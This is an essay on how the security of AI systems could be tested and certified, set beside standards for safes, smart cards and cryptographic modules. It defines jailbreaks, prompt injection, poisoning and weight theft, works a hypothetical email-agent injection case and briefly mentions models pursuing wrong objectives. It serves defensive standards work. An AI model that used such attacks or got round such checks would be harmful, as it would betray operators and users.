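# Standards for testing and measuring the security of AI systems, compared with mature engineering standards

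## What a security testing standard is and why security is hard to measure

A security test standard is a published document that specifies what a tester attacks and how, what the tester measures, and which result counts as a pass. Makers of safes, smart cards, body armour and fingerprint readers use such standards to sell their products, but makers of AI systems have very few of them. Siva Kumar (2022), a Microsoft engineer who works on securing machine learning, noted in the talk *Why Has Your Toaster Been through More Security Testing* that a toaster carries a UL (Underwriters Laboratory) sticker indicating that it is relatively unlikely to catch fire on its own, while no AI system carried a seal showing that it could resist deliberate manipulation.

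UL Solutions, the company behind the sticker, has since published UL 3115, a set of safety criteria for AI-based products (UL Solutions, 2025). It has certified the first two products against them, an energy management system for data centres and a platform for running buildings (UL Solutions, 2026). In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, spoke of testing how a system responds under different conditions, but he also said that the service is for now done entirely through document review, with no physical testing.

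The sticker on the toaster has its origins in fire insurance. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a textbook chapter on how engineers come to trust a system, Anderson (2020) recounts that American insurers set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 because they feared fires from electric lightbulbs. The laboratory began approving security products in 1913. The insurers had a reason to want honest results, since they paid for the fires and burglaries. Buyers did too, because few people can judge a lock by looking at it. When customers cannot measure quality, bad products drive out good ones. Economists call this a lemons market, and Anderson thinks security has been one for generations.

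### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the terms come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 17000. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, which Carnahan and Phelps (2018) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains them. A standard, in the general sense, is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This broad definition includes standards for paper sizes and screw threads. UL 3115 does not yet meet it because UL Solutions wrote the criteria itself. UL Solutions calls them an "outline of investigation", a type of document it uses for new technologies that have no established UL standard.

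Carnahan and Phelps use a water pipe to show how standards, testing and certification relate. A standard for the pipe might set a pass mark, the pressure the pipe must withstand. It would also include a test method, the procedure a laboratory follows to find out whether a sample meets the pass mark. The laboratory only reports what it measured. Based on that report, either the manufacturer states that the product conforms, which is called a supplier's declaration, or an independent third party does, which is called certification.

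An accreditation body sits one level above laboratories and certifiers. It examines them and formally recognises that they are competent to do a particular job. The current wording of ISO/IEC 17000, reproduced in *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from the European cloud-computing association Gaia-X, also asks for impartiality and consistent operation. The certifier vouches for the pipe itself, and a buyer cannot learn anything about a particular product from a laboratory's accreditation.

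The rule that the pipe must hold a given pressure in a defined test is an outcome requirement. The manufacturer may use any material and design that passes the test. A process requirement is a rule about what an organisation must do. The best-known example in security is ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. A certifier compares an organisation's written policies and procedures with the standard, then periodically audits whether the organisation follows them. The certificate describes how the organisation runs its security. It doesn't measure how long its products would hold out against an attacker, and a well-run organisation can still ship a weak product.

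A complete security test standard has seven working parts:

1. The scope and the attacker: which product and which parts of it the test covers, and what goals, skill, tools, knowledge, access and time the test assumes on the attacker's side. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element may be faulty.
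2. The unit of measurement. For a pipe this is pressure; for safes and smart cards it is some measure of the effort that an attack takes.
3. The test procedure: what the tester does to the product, and how far the tester may improvise.
4. The pass mark.
5. The written requirements, clause by clause, whether they concern the product's performance or the organisation's conduct.
6. The laboratory: who runs the test, who checks their competence, and whether a second laboratory would get the same result.
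7. The upkeep, meaning what happens after the certificate is out. The US Federal Communications Commission, for instance, makes the certifiers of radio transmitters go on obtaining samples from suppliers or from the market and checking that they still conform.

Much of this has yet to be done for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field needs, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Specifications for top-tier red teaming (testing a system by having people or programs try to break it) came second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits, and they disclose that it could profit if others took up the recommendations. That is a reason for some caution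 about the ranking, though it gives less reason to doubt that these specifications and protocols are missing.

### Why security differs from strength

The strength of a water pipe is easy to measure because water presses on the whole wall and does not search for thin spots or learn from failed attempts, as an attacker can. A laboratory that bursts enough samples can predict fairly well how the rest of the batch will behave, and the prediction will still hold next year.

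An attacker looks for the weakest part of a system. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) quotes a security textbook's principle that a defender must assume an intruder will use any available way in. Strong parts of a product therefore do not make up for weak ones. If a vault door resists drilling for an hour but the wall beside it gives way in five minutes, the vault holds for only five minutes. A tester who spends the whole budget on the door will miss this, however accurately they measure the door's strength.

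Counting break-ins in the field instead of testing in a laboratory, as road safety agencies count crashes, often fails to show whether a protective measure works. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains why people who use a worthwhile measure may suffer no fewer break-ins than people who don't. The measure may be a second line of defence that matters only when the first one fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may be ignoring a real weakness because an easier route to the same target is open. Or the attack may be rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would typically have to watch millions of users for several years to see a statistically significant difference.

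That leaves deliberate attack as the main source of evidence. One successful attack proves that a product is insecure, but even after many failed attempts, the next one could still succeed.

Herley expressed this asymmetry using a set, Y, of all things, such as passwords, that will keep an asset from harm. Seeing a password broken shows that it is outside Y, but no observation can show that something is inside Y, because the harm may just not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that did not show that the password was in Y.

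The claim that a defensive measure is necessary for security, so that any system without it is insecure, is unfalsifiable. Refuting it would require a system that lacks the measure and is secure, and no observation can show that a system is secure. The claim that a measure is sufficient for security can be falsified, because a single break of a system that has the measure refutes it. Herley worries that waste builds up over time, because new attacks keep giving defenders reasons to add measures but no observation can give them a reason to drop one. Nor can anyone rank the measures by importance.

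People claim both that a product is secure if it passes a standard's test and that a product is insecure if it lacks a particular control. Anyone who breaks a certified product refutes the first claim, which is one of sufficiency, but no evidence can refute the second, which is one of necessity. For that reason alone, a standard made of mandatory controls tends to grow longer, whether or not the controls improve security.

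Herley argues that neither of the two obvious ways around this problem can establish that a security measure is necessary. The first is to define security as meeting a stated list of goals. A tester can observe whether a product meets the goals, but an attacker can do something the list doesn't cover. Anderson gives the example of high-security locks. In 2000, a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking for ten minutes and set no requirement for bumping, another way of opening a lock without its key. By 2010, bumping tools had improved enough to be a major threat to locks that still met every goal on the list.

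The other way to establish security is mathematical proof. Cryptographers have proved that the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a secret key is secure if a certain computation is too hard for any attacker. Such proofs are valuable, and Herley does not dispute them. But they rest on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, and a proof adds no information about the world beyond what its assumptions contain. For AI systems, recent mathematical work suggests that security cannot be guaranteed once and for all. NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

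### The bounded claim

Testers can make a security claim falsifiable by specifying a time limit and the other conditions of the test. Herley's first proposition allows for this, since he writes that a claim that an event will occur cannot be falsified "unless an interval is specified". For example, testers can replace the untestable claim "this safe is secure" with "two skilled people who have the drawings and the listed tools will not open this safe within thirty minutes", which is false if they open it in twenty. The conditions have to be precise. Herley's example of a loose one is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which nobody can convincingly show that a test met.

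Researchers have tried to measure computer security in this way for decades. A 1996 *Conference Report* describes an early experiment in which students attacked a computer system, and their breach times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. That mean depends on the students as well as the system, unlike the bursting pressure of a pipe, which is a property of the pipe alone.

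Even when the claim is bounded, a pass corroborates it but does not prove it. The two people who failed to open the safe are a sample of all the people who fit the description, and another pair might have opened it. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot apply the old philosophical point about swans to security research: however many white swans an observer has seen, the next may be black. How much a pass is worth as corroboration depends on how hard the testers tried.

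The bounded claim also covers less than a buyer wants to know. Anderson suggests that a rough measure of assurance in a new product is whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough, but asks how to define "enough" or "the system". He criticized the older evaluation schemes, including the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of computing products. He wrote in 2020 that most people would find it quaint to trust a device because somebody had paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years earlier. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, similarly complains that certificates in general show which version and configuration an evaluator examined, but not whether the product is secure today. Slone describes the same limit for UL Solutions certificates.

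These objections are fair criticisms of how people read certificates, but much weaker as arguments against testing. Without a claim that specifies a date and a type of attacker, buyers are back in a lemons market, where they can't judge a product's security and rely on the brand name. Such a claim at least lets them compare the attacker it covers with the attackers they expect to face.

### What there is to attack in an AI system

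An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, the automatic adjustment of a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) to fit example data. Programmers do not write this behaviour as rules that a tester could read and check. A deployed AI system is the model plus everything the operator adds to it: standing instructions, input and output filters, monitoring, and connections to data. Its safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help or obeying an attacker. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a command line.

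NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on such systems, which sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack comes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Five kinds of attack matter most here:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it, as when marks on a road sign lead a car's vision system to take it for a different sign.
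- Data poisoning: the attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Model theft: the attacker copies the weights, or builds an imitation of the model from its answers.
- Jailbreak: the attacker finds an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards forbid.
- Prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in data that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. Against an agent, the same attack also goes by the name of agent hijacking.

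Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the person using the system, whereas in a prompt injection that person is usually the victim of a third party who may never use the system.

Herley's asymmetry applies to all five. A thousand refused requests do not rule out a wording that would have worked, while one success proves that the safeguards can be broken, provided that people can agree it was a success. They can agree about a safe, because its door is either open or shut. With a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the answer really was the harmful help that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. A good result against one attack also does not carry over to the others. For example, a model that is very hard to jailbreak may have its weights on a server that is easy to break into.

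## Deciding what is tested and against which attacker

Before a laboratory starts work, someone must decide which parts of the product the testers will attack and describe the attacker they will imitate. Weaknesses in other parts, or ones that attacker lacks the means to exploit, don't affect the result. Mature standards therefore cover scope at length.

### Common Criteria

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the part of the product being evaluated is called the target of evaluation. Everything else, such as the building, network, administrators and other software, belongs to the operational environment, which the evaluators assume works as it should. The vendor describes the target in a document called the security target, which also sets out the assets to protect, the threats, the assumptions about the environment and the security functions the vendor claims. The evaluators then check the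 product against this document, and "nothing more is examined, and nothing less", as Patel, a former evaluator, wrote in *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail.

A protection profile is a template for a category of product, such as firewalls. Governments, buyers or groups of manufacturers write the profile, which sets out the threats and requirements that all products in the category share. A vendor who claims conformance to a profile includes the profile's requirements in the security target and fills in the details. Without profiles, every vendor would write its claims from scratch, and buyers could not compare two firewalls.

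The scheme is best known for its seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which grade how closely the evaluators examined the product. A higher level does not mean that the product has more security functions. EAL1 involves little more than functional testing. At EAL4 the evaluators also see the detailed design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor has to supply a mathematical verification of the design. One component of each level, the vulnerability analysis, specifies how capable an attacker the product is tested against. The evaluators try to break the product with the effort that such an attacker could make, which the scheme scores as attack potential, from basic to high. A profile can raise this component alone. Smart card chips, for example, are often evaluated at EAL4 or EAL5 with the vulnerability analysis raised to the top grade. Vendors advertise such additions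 with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+".

The United States has dropped the levels, and its scheme uses exact conformance, under which evaluators test every product in a category against the same profile. Buyers can compare products fairly but can no longer opt for a deeper examination. Patel points out that these evaluations assume an attacker of basic attack potential, with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, although the products that need certificates tend to attract much more capable attackers.

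### From scope to tests: a smart card chip

The protection profile that chipmakers commonly use for smart card chips shows how a scope turns into a list of tests. Its target of evaluation is the chip and the manufacturer's own low-level software. The bank's operating system and payment application are outside. The assets are the data and software stored on the chip and the services it provides, such as random numbers for making keys. The attacker has high attack potential and physical possession of the card, as a thief or a dishonest cardholder would. Each threat leads to a requirement, and each requirement gives the laboratory something to try:

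| Threat | Requirement | What the laboratory tries |
|---|---|---|
| Power use or emissions give away secret keys | Signals from the chip do not expose protected data | Record the signals while the chip uses a key, then try to recover the key |
| The attacker reads or alters the circuits directly | The chip resists physical probing and manipulation | Open the package and try to reach the memory and wiring |
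| Abnormal voltage, temperature or light causes a useful error | The chip tolerates the disturbance or stops in a secure state | Disturb the chip and look for skipped checks or faulty output |
| The attacker uses functions left over from factory testing | Those functions are unavailable or harmless after delivery | Try to switch them back on |
| The attacker predicts the random numbers | The generator meets a stated quality measure | Examine the noise source and run statistical tests on its output |

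A chip's certificate does not cover the bank card that contains it. The card needs a second evaluation, called a composite evaluation, in which evaluators reuse the chip's results, check that the card's software follows the chipmaker's security guidance, and attack the chip and software together. This evaluation still covers nothing beyond the card's metal contacts. Patel recalls a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal into which a shopper puts the card. Attackers defeated it by passing a paperclip through a small hole in the casing to tap a data line inside, which the chip's results did not cover.

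A vendor can also weaken an evaluation by assigning security functions to the product's environment. If the security target states that a company directory will check users' identities, authentication becomes an assumption about the environment, and nobody tests it. Patel accepts that each such delegation may be reasonable, but a product can end up with a certificate even though the evaluators never examined its most-used features. Vendors have an incentive to delegate because a smaller target is cheaper to evaluate. If the target is too broad, however, the vendor must produce design evidence for other companies' components, which it may not have.

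### FIPS 140-3 and IEC 62443

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, boxes and programs that store keys and encrypt data. The vendor must define a cryptographic boundary, a continuous perimeter around all the hardware, software and firmware in the module, and specify every interface through which data crosses it. The standard has four levels of security. A Level 1 module needs no physical protection beyond ordinary production-grade parts. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible traces. A Level 3 module must have a strong enclosure, erase its keys if someone opens a cover, and identify each operator individually. A Level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures.

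Under FIPS 140-3, laboratories rate a module separately in several areas, from physical security to self-tests, and its overall level is the lowest of those ratings. A module with a Level 4 casing and Level 2 authentication is therefore a Level 2 module. This follows the principle that an attacker will target the weakest part, at least inside the module's boundary. However, the standard does not specify the attacker's budget or skill level, so a buyer has to infer them from the protections.

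IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems of factories and power plants, defines its security levels by the type of attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specific knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 attackers have the same means and knowledge as those at level 3, but extended resources and high motivation. The plant's owner divides the equipment into zones and sets a target level for each.

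A table then lists the features a product needs for each level of attacker. For logging in to a control system, level 1 requires only that the system identify and authenticate its human users. Level 2 adds a unique identity for each person, level 3 adds a second factor (such as a code from a token) for access from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires the second factor on all networks. Assessors can check these features quickly and will probably agree on the result. But checking for a second factor does not simulate an attacker with "moderate resources", and the claim that the feature would stop one rests on the judgement of the committee that wrote the table.

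IEC 62443 also separates the security level a component can support from the level an installation achieves, and AI security standards need to do the same. For example, a controller capable of level 3 may sit in a plant that achieves only level 1 because the operator left two-factor authentication switched off.

### Why the line is harder to draw around AI

The British security think tank RUSI notes in *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that one model can underpin many AI systems with different risk profiles.

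Suppose a company sells the same model in two products: a homework helper with a strict filter on its answers and no tools, and an agent that reads a manager's email and can reply to it. Testers spend a month trying to jailbreak the homework helper and fail. Their result does not show that the model itself resists jailbreaks, because the filter may have blocked harmful answers that the model produced. It also does not show whether the email agent resists prompt injection, because the homework helper never receives text from strangers, as the agent does when they email the manager.

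Changing any part of the system can change the test result. A different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) can change what the model is willing to discuss. A new data source gives access to attackers who previously had none. A new tool leaves the model as easy to fool as before but makes its errors more harmful, because an error that used to produce a bad paragraph can now send a file to a stranger. Conversely, a model that is easy to manipulate may be acceptable in a system that has no tools and reads nothing confidential.

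In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation defined an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. It asked the public how threats vary with the model's capability, the scaffolding, the tools and where the system is deployed, and whether the effectiveness of security controls varies in the same way. The Center would probably not have asked if testers had an accepted rule for converting a model's test result into a result for the whole product.

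Composite evaluation, which tests a model once and then tests each product built on it, looks promising. NIST has asked what documentation from model developers would help companies that build agents. For smart cards, the chipmaker's security guidance fills this role. Such guidance is harder to write for a model than for a chip, because a chipmaker can list the conditions under which the chip's protections hold. Patel argues that Common Criteria depends on such lists, since a vendor claims certain protocols and key sizes and the evaluator checks them one by one. A trained model's behaviour is a learned function that comes with no such list, and people discover its typical failures only after they occur. Patel finds it unclear what a security requirement for such a component should assert.

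Testers can still freeze one complete system and test that. A security target for the email agent would name the model version, the system prompt, the filters, each tool and its permissions, every source of text the agent reads, and the people who can write to those sources. The resulting claim would be narrow, but no narrower than a Common Criteria certificate, which also holds for one version in one configuration. However, an operator can rewrite the agent's system prompt in a minute, unlike the wiring of a smart card chip, which nobody can change after delivery.

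### NIST's taxonomy as a common scope

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2 (2025 edition), is the closest thing AI has to a shared list of threats. It separates attacks on predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, from attacks on generative AI. The main classes for predictive AI are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In a privacy attack, the attacker recovers training data or facts about it, or extracts the model itself through queries. The main classes for generative AI are supply-chain attacks, such as poisoned training data or a tampered model; direct prompting attacks, which include jailbreaks; and indirect prompt injection.

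An attack takes place at either the training stage or the deployment stage. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong output, to extract private information or, for generative AI, to enable misuse that the developer has tried to prevent. The attacker's capabilities may include controlling training data, querying the model, and controlling a resource that the system reads. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals to no knowledge of the model. A malicious message sent to the email agent to extract private information would be a deployment-stage attack by someone who controls a resource that the agent reads and may know nothing about the model.

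This would make a good first chapter for a protection profile. It gives testers common names for attacks and makes omissions visible, since readers can see that a report covering only direct prompting has left out indirect injection. But it does not specify how much time, money or skill the attacker has, so one laboratory could test "indirect prompt injection" for an afternoon and another for a year. It also does not contain product requirements or pass marks.

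The focus on machine learning also leaves gaps in the taxonomy, both for ordinary intrusions and for failures that involve no attacker. Copying the weights from a badly protected server, for example, is largely outside its scope. In its request on agents, NIST also set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, to focus on new risks. That is sensible for a research agenda, but a certificate with the same scope would not cover a faulty login page. The request did cover uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective on their own, a risk that fits no attacker model.

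### RAND's security levels

For the theft of weights, AI has an attacker scale more precise than the one in IEC 62443. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set it out in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, a US research institute. They defined five categories of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding category:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
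|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

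These figures at least make a claim of security specific. At SL3 a company could even test the claim directly by hiring ten experienced people for several months to try to get the weights. This is not feasible at SL5, where the attackers' budget is 10,000 times the $100,000 that Anderson gave as the price of a laboratory evaluation, and they have infrastructure and access that states build up over decades. At the upper levels, an assessor therefore has to compare a company's defences with a list of recommended measures and judge whether the defences would hold.

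A dispute in December 2026 shows how uncertain such judgements are. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed both companies at or below level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on securing companies' internal models, gives a similar estimate for frontier AI companies in general. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, but that Anthropic's own August risk report had put sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The rating is therefore probably about right. A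 laboratory working to a security test standard would have had access to those systems and a written procedure, so Anthropic could not have raised this objection.

### What SL5 requires and how much of it a tester could check

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn one of RAND's levels, the top one, into requirements. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from AI companies. It uses RAND's attacker, with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars, and is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. The assets to be protected are the weights of the most capable models, the research and software behind them, and the models' inputs and outputs. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips,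 and leaves defences aimed specifically at a misbehaving AI model to later versions.

The design is a network with no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines. Only these machines have direct access to the weights, and they run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The machines stand in windowless, shielded rooms modelled on US facilities for classified intelligence. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, always at least two at a time. AI chips must protect the data they process even from the computers that host them.

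The most distinctive measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A thief who had defeated every other defence would need about 93 days to copy one terabyte of model weights through an outgoing line limited to one megabit per second, and 25 years at ten kilobits per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs to send out.

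Some of the requirements are already testable. Racks that hold the weights must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power, across a stated range of frequencies. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, and both must hold a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores the material. The company must also test a sample of its AI chips, for instance to confirm that they reject unsigned code.

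Nearly all the numerical pass marks come from older fields. Where the subject is new, the draft mostly lets each company choose the number. A tester could easily measure the outgoing data rate, but each company sets its own limit and decides how often to test whether data can get out. The chips need tamper protection, but each company decides which mechanisms are enough. Two companies with very different defences could therefore both claim to meet the draft.

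Some other requirements have no adequate test yet. Companies must screen all incoming data for poisoning and jailbreak attempts, but Thiergart and colleagues state that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they list how to test such detectors as an open question. They also doubt that private background checks can keep out a state's agents. Even the borrowed requirements may be designed for too weak an attacker. The draft leaves open whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is sufficient, and notes that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, which an SL5 attacker would certainly attempt.

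The company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facilities. In conformity assessment terms, this is closer to a supplier's declaration than to certification, and the draft explicitly raises the question of whether it gives meaningful assurance. SL5 is a demanding building specification with some good component tests, but it could not yet support a certificate that the system as a whole would stop the attacker it names.

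Gekker and colleagues list technical standards with measurable security baselines among their priorities for the field. For RAND's scale, that would mean specifying what each level requires and how an assessor can tell whether a company has met it. They disclose that two of the three authors from Irregular, a company that stands to gain from such standards, are co-founders and hold equity in it. RAND gave the full disclosure to the paper's independent reviewers and told them to look for signs that the method favoured the authors' interests.

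This circle is small, and the reviewers could do little to change that. Sella Nevo led the RAND report, is a senior author of the agenda and has proposed, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a national programme to reach the top level. Dan Lahav of Irregular worked on both the report and the agenda, and two of his colleagues contributed to the SL5 draft. The dispute over the two companies' ratings shows that their case for measurable levels is sound. But people outside the circle should help set the numbers, because whoever sets them also decides how much testing companies will have to buy.

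## How safes, smart cards and ciphers are rated by the effort needed to break them

RAND's security levels describe attackers by the people, time and money they have. The standards for safes, smart cards and ciphers use similar terms to rate the product itself, by how much effort an attacker needs to break it. A buyer can then compare that effort with the value of what the product protects.

An early public measurement of this kind was made in London in 1851. The lockmaker Bramah had for decades displayed a lock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to pick it. Alfred Hobbs, who had come to the Great Exhibition to represent an American lockmaker, took up the offer after opening Chubb's "detector" lock, which the public also thought unpickable. According to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, he had a month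 with Bramah's lock in an apartment above the shop. He could use any tools but had to leave the lock undamaged and working. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours spread over 16 days. As the Linda Hall Library recounts, the committee overseeing the contest paid him but was unhappy, because a burglar could hardly have worked in that way.

The committee had a point about the attacker, but the measurement was still valid. Hobbs had refuted the claim that the lock was unpickable, but he had also shown that a master lockpicker with purpose-made instruments and no interruptions needed 51 hours to open it. That was a very good result for a shopkeeper worried about burglars.

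### Minutes: safes and doors

Modern safe tests keep the stopwatch but fix the attacker's tools and numbers in advance. The main American standard is UL 687, or ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), from the arm of UL that publishes standards. Its basic grade is TL-15, where TL stands for "tool". A test for that grade runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer submits a safe that meets some construction rules. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* lists a UL-listed combination lock and a weight of at least 750 pounds, or instructions for anchoring a lighter safe.
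2. Two people attack the door and front face with common hand and power tools, such as hammers, drills and pry bars.
3. A stopwatch measures net working time, which Safe and Vault Store defines as the time during which tools are in contact with the safe. The clock stops while the testers change a drill bit or discuss what to try next.
4. The testers succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches, about two-thirds the area of a playing card, right through the door or front.
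5. The safe earns the grade if they have not succeeded after 15 minutes.

TL-30 doubles the time to 30 minutes and adds cutting wheels and power saws. In both grades, testers attack only the front of the safe. In grades ending in "X6", such as TL-30X6, they attack all six faces. TRTL grades add cutting torches, and the top grade, TXTL-60X6, also adds explosives.

Safe sellers disagree about how to count the 30 minutes in a TL-30 rating. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* describes the test as 30 "man-minutes", which two testers would use up in 15 minutes. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* gives the two testers 30 minutes of net working time. The second reading fits the definition of net working time, so a buyer who relied on the first would underestimate the testers' working time by half.

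UL's grades combine time and tools only coarsely, since each grade has one list of tools and one time. The European standard for safes and strongrooms, EN 1143-1, which Malaysia has adopted in Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), puts both into a single number, measured in resistance units:

resistance value = sum of (working time × tool coefficient) + sum of basic values

Working time is how many minutes the testers use a tool. Each tool has a coefficient, which is higher for more powerful tools, and a basic value, which is a fixed amount that reflects the difficulty of obtaining the tool and bringing it to the safe.

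Suppose, with invented coefficients, that the testers spend 6 minutes with hand tools rated at 5 units a minute and 8 minutes with a powered cutter rated at 10. The hand tools have no basic value, and the cutter's basic value adds 15 units. The attack then scores 6 × 5 + 8 × 10 + 15 = 125 units. Grade III requires 120 units for complete access and Grade IV requires 180, so on this attack the safe could reach Grade III. A heavier tool, with a coefficient of 30 and a basic value of 40, might open the same safe in 3 minutes, which scores 3 × 30 + 40 = 130 units. The lowest score sets the grade, so the first attack counts even though it takes longer. Each grade also has a lower threshold for partial access, which means a hole big enough for a hand.

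The coefficients therefore determine how much time counts relative to equipment. A committee has to choose them, and different coefficients would change how some safes rank.

BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020), the British standard for doors, shutters, fences and similar barriers, rates tools and time separately, so it needs no exchange rate between them. A rating such as C5 has a letter from A to H for the toolkit and a number for the minutes of delay (1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20). Toolkit A simulates an opportunist with tools that are easy to hide, such as a knife, pliers, screwdrivers and fishing line. Toolkit C includes a crowbar, an axe and a small gas torch, and toolkit D adds a battery-powered grinder. One person attacks at a time with toolkits A to E, and two people attack with F to H.

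The testers first study the manufacturer's drawings for weak points and may make exploratory attacks. They then choose the methods they think will produce the shortest working time. Each tester picks a kit from the permitted list, within a weight limit, and may pick a new one for the next attempt. The attack succeeds if an oval block measuring 400 by 225 millimetres, roughly the cross-section of a person, can pass through the barrier. For a 5-minute rating, the testers have 5 minutes of working time within a total of 20 minutes, which also covers rests, tool changes and inspections. They repeat the attacks until they have covered every aspect of the product that an intruder could reach.

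These delays can also be added together. BRE Global considers that a site needing 10 minutes' delay against toolkit F is more likely to get it from two F5 barriers, one behind the other, than from a single F10 barrier. Adding the delays is valid only if the burglar gains nothing from the first barrier that helps with the second, and if the surrounding wall is at least as strong as the door, an assumption that also underlies the LPS 1175 test.

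Insurers use the grades to decide how much they will cover. American Security Safes notes that they may require a TL-listed safe for certain levels of cover. British insurers typically cover up to £10,000 in cash overnight in a Grade I safe under EN 1143-1 and £35,000 in a Grade III, with ten times as much for jewellery. They may also ask for an alarm, because half an hour of resistance is much more useful if somebody will arrive within that time.

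*SAFE BURGLARY RATINGS EXPLAINED*, a locksmith's guide, describes a simpler insurance industry scheme, whose B and C classes depend on the thickness of the steel and involve no timed attack. A class C safe has a door at least an inch thick. Thickness is easy to check, but the rating does not reflect the quality of the design or the lock. Insurers have since helped to write timed tests, and the Association of Insurance Surveyors took part in preparing LPS 1175.

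### Points: smart cards and other chips

Common Criteria evaluators rate an attack on a smart card chip by adding up points for everything the attack needs, and they call the total the attack potential. Time alone would be a poor measure because an attacker can steal the card and work on it for months, and the difficulty may lie in getting a rare microscope or a confidential design document.

The current European version of the table is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators give each attack two scores. The identification score measures the effort needed to devise the attack and demonstrate it for the first time. The exploitation score measures the effort needed to repeat it on another card, usually by a different person who has step-by-step instructions. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry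 body for secure chips, points out that the general Common Criteria method combines these phases. Smart card issuers wanted them separate because an attack that was hard to devise may be easy to repeat.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
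| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
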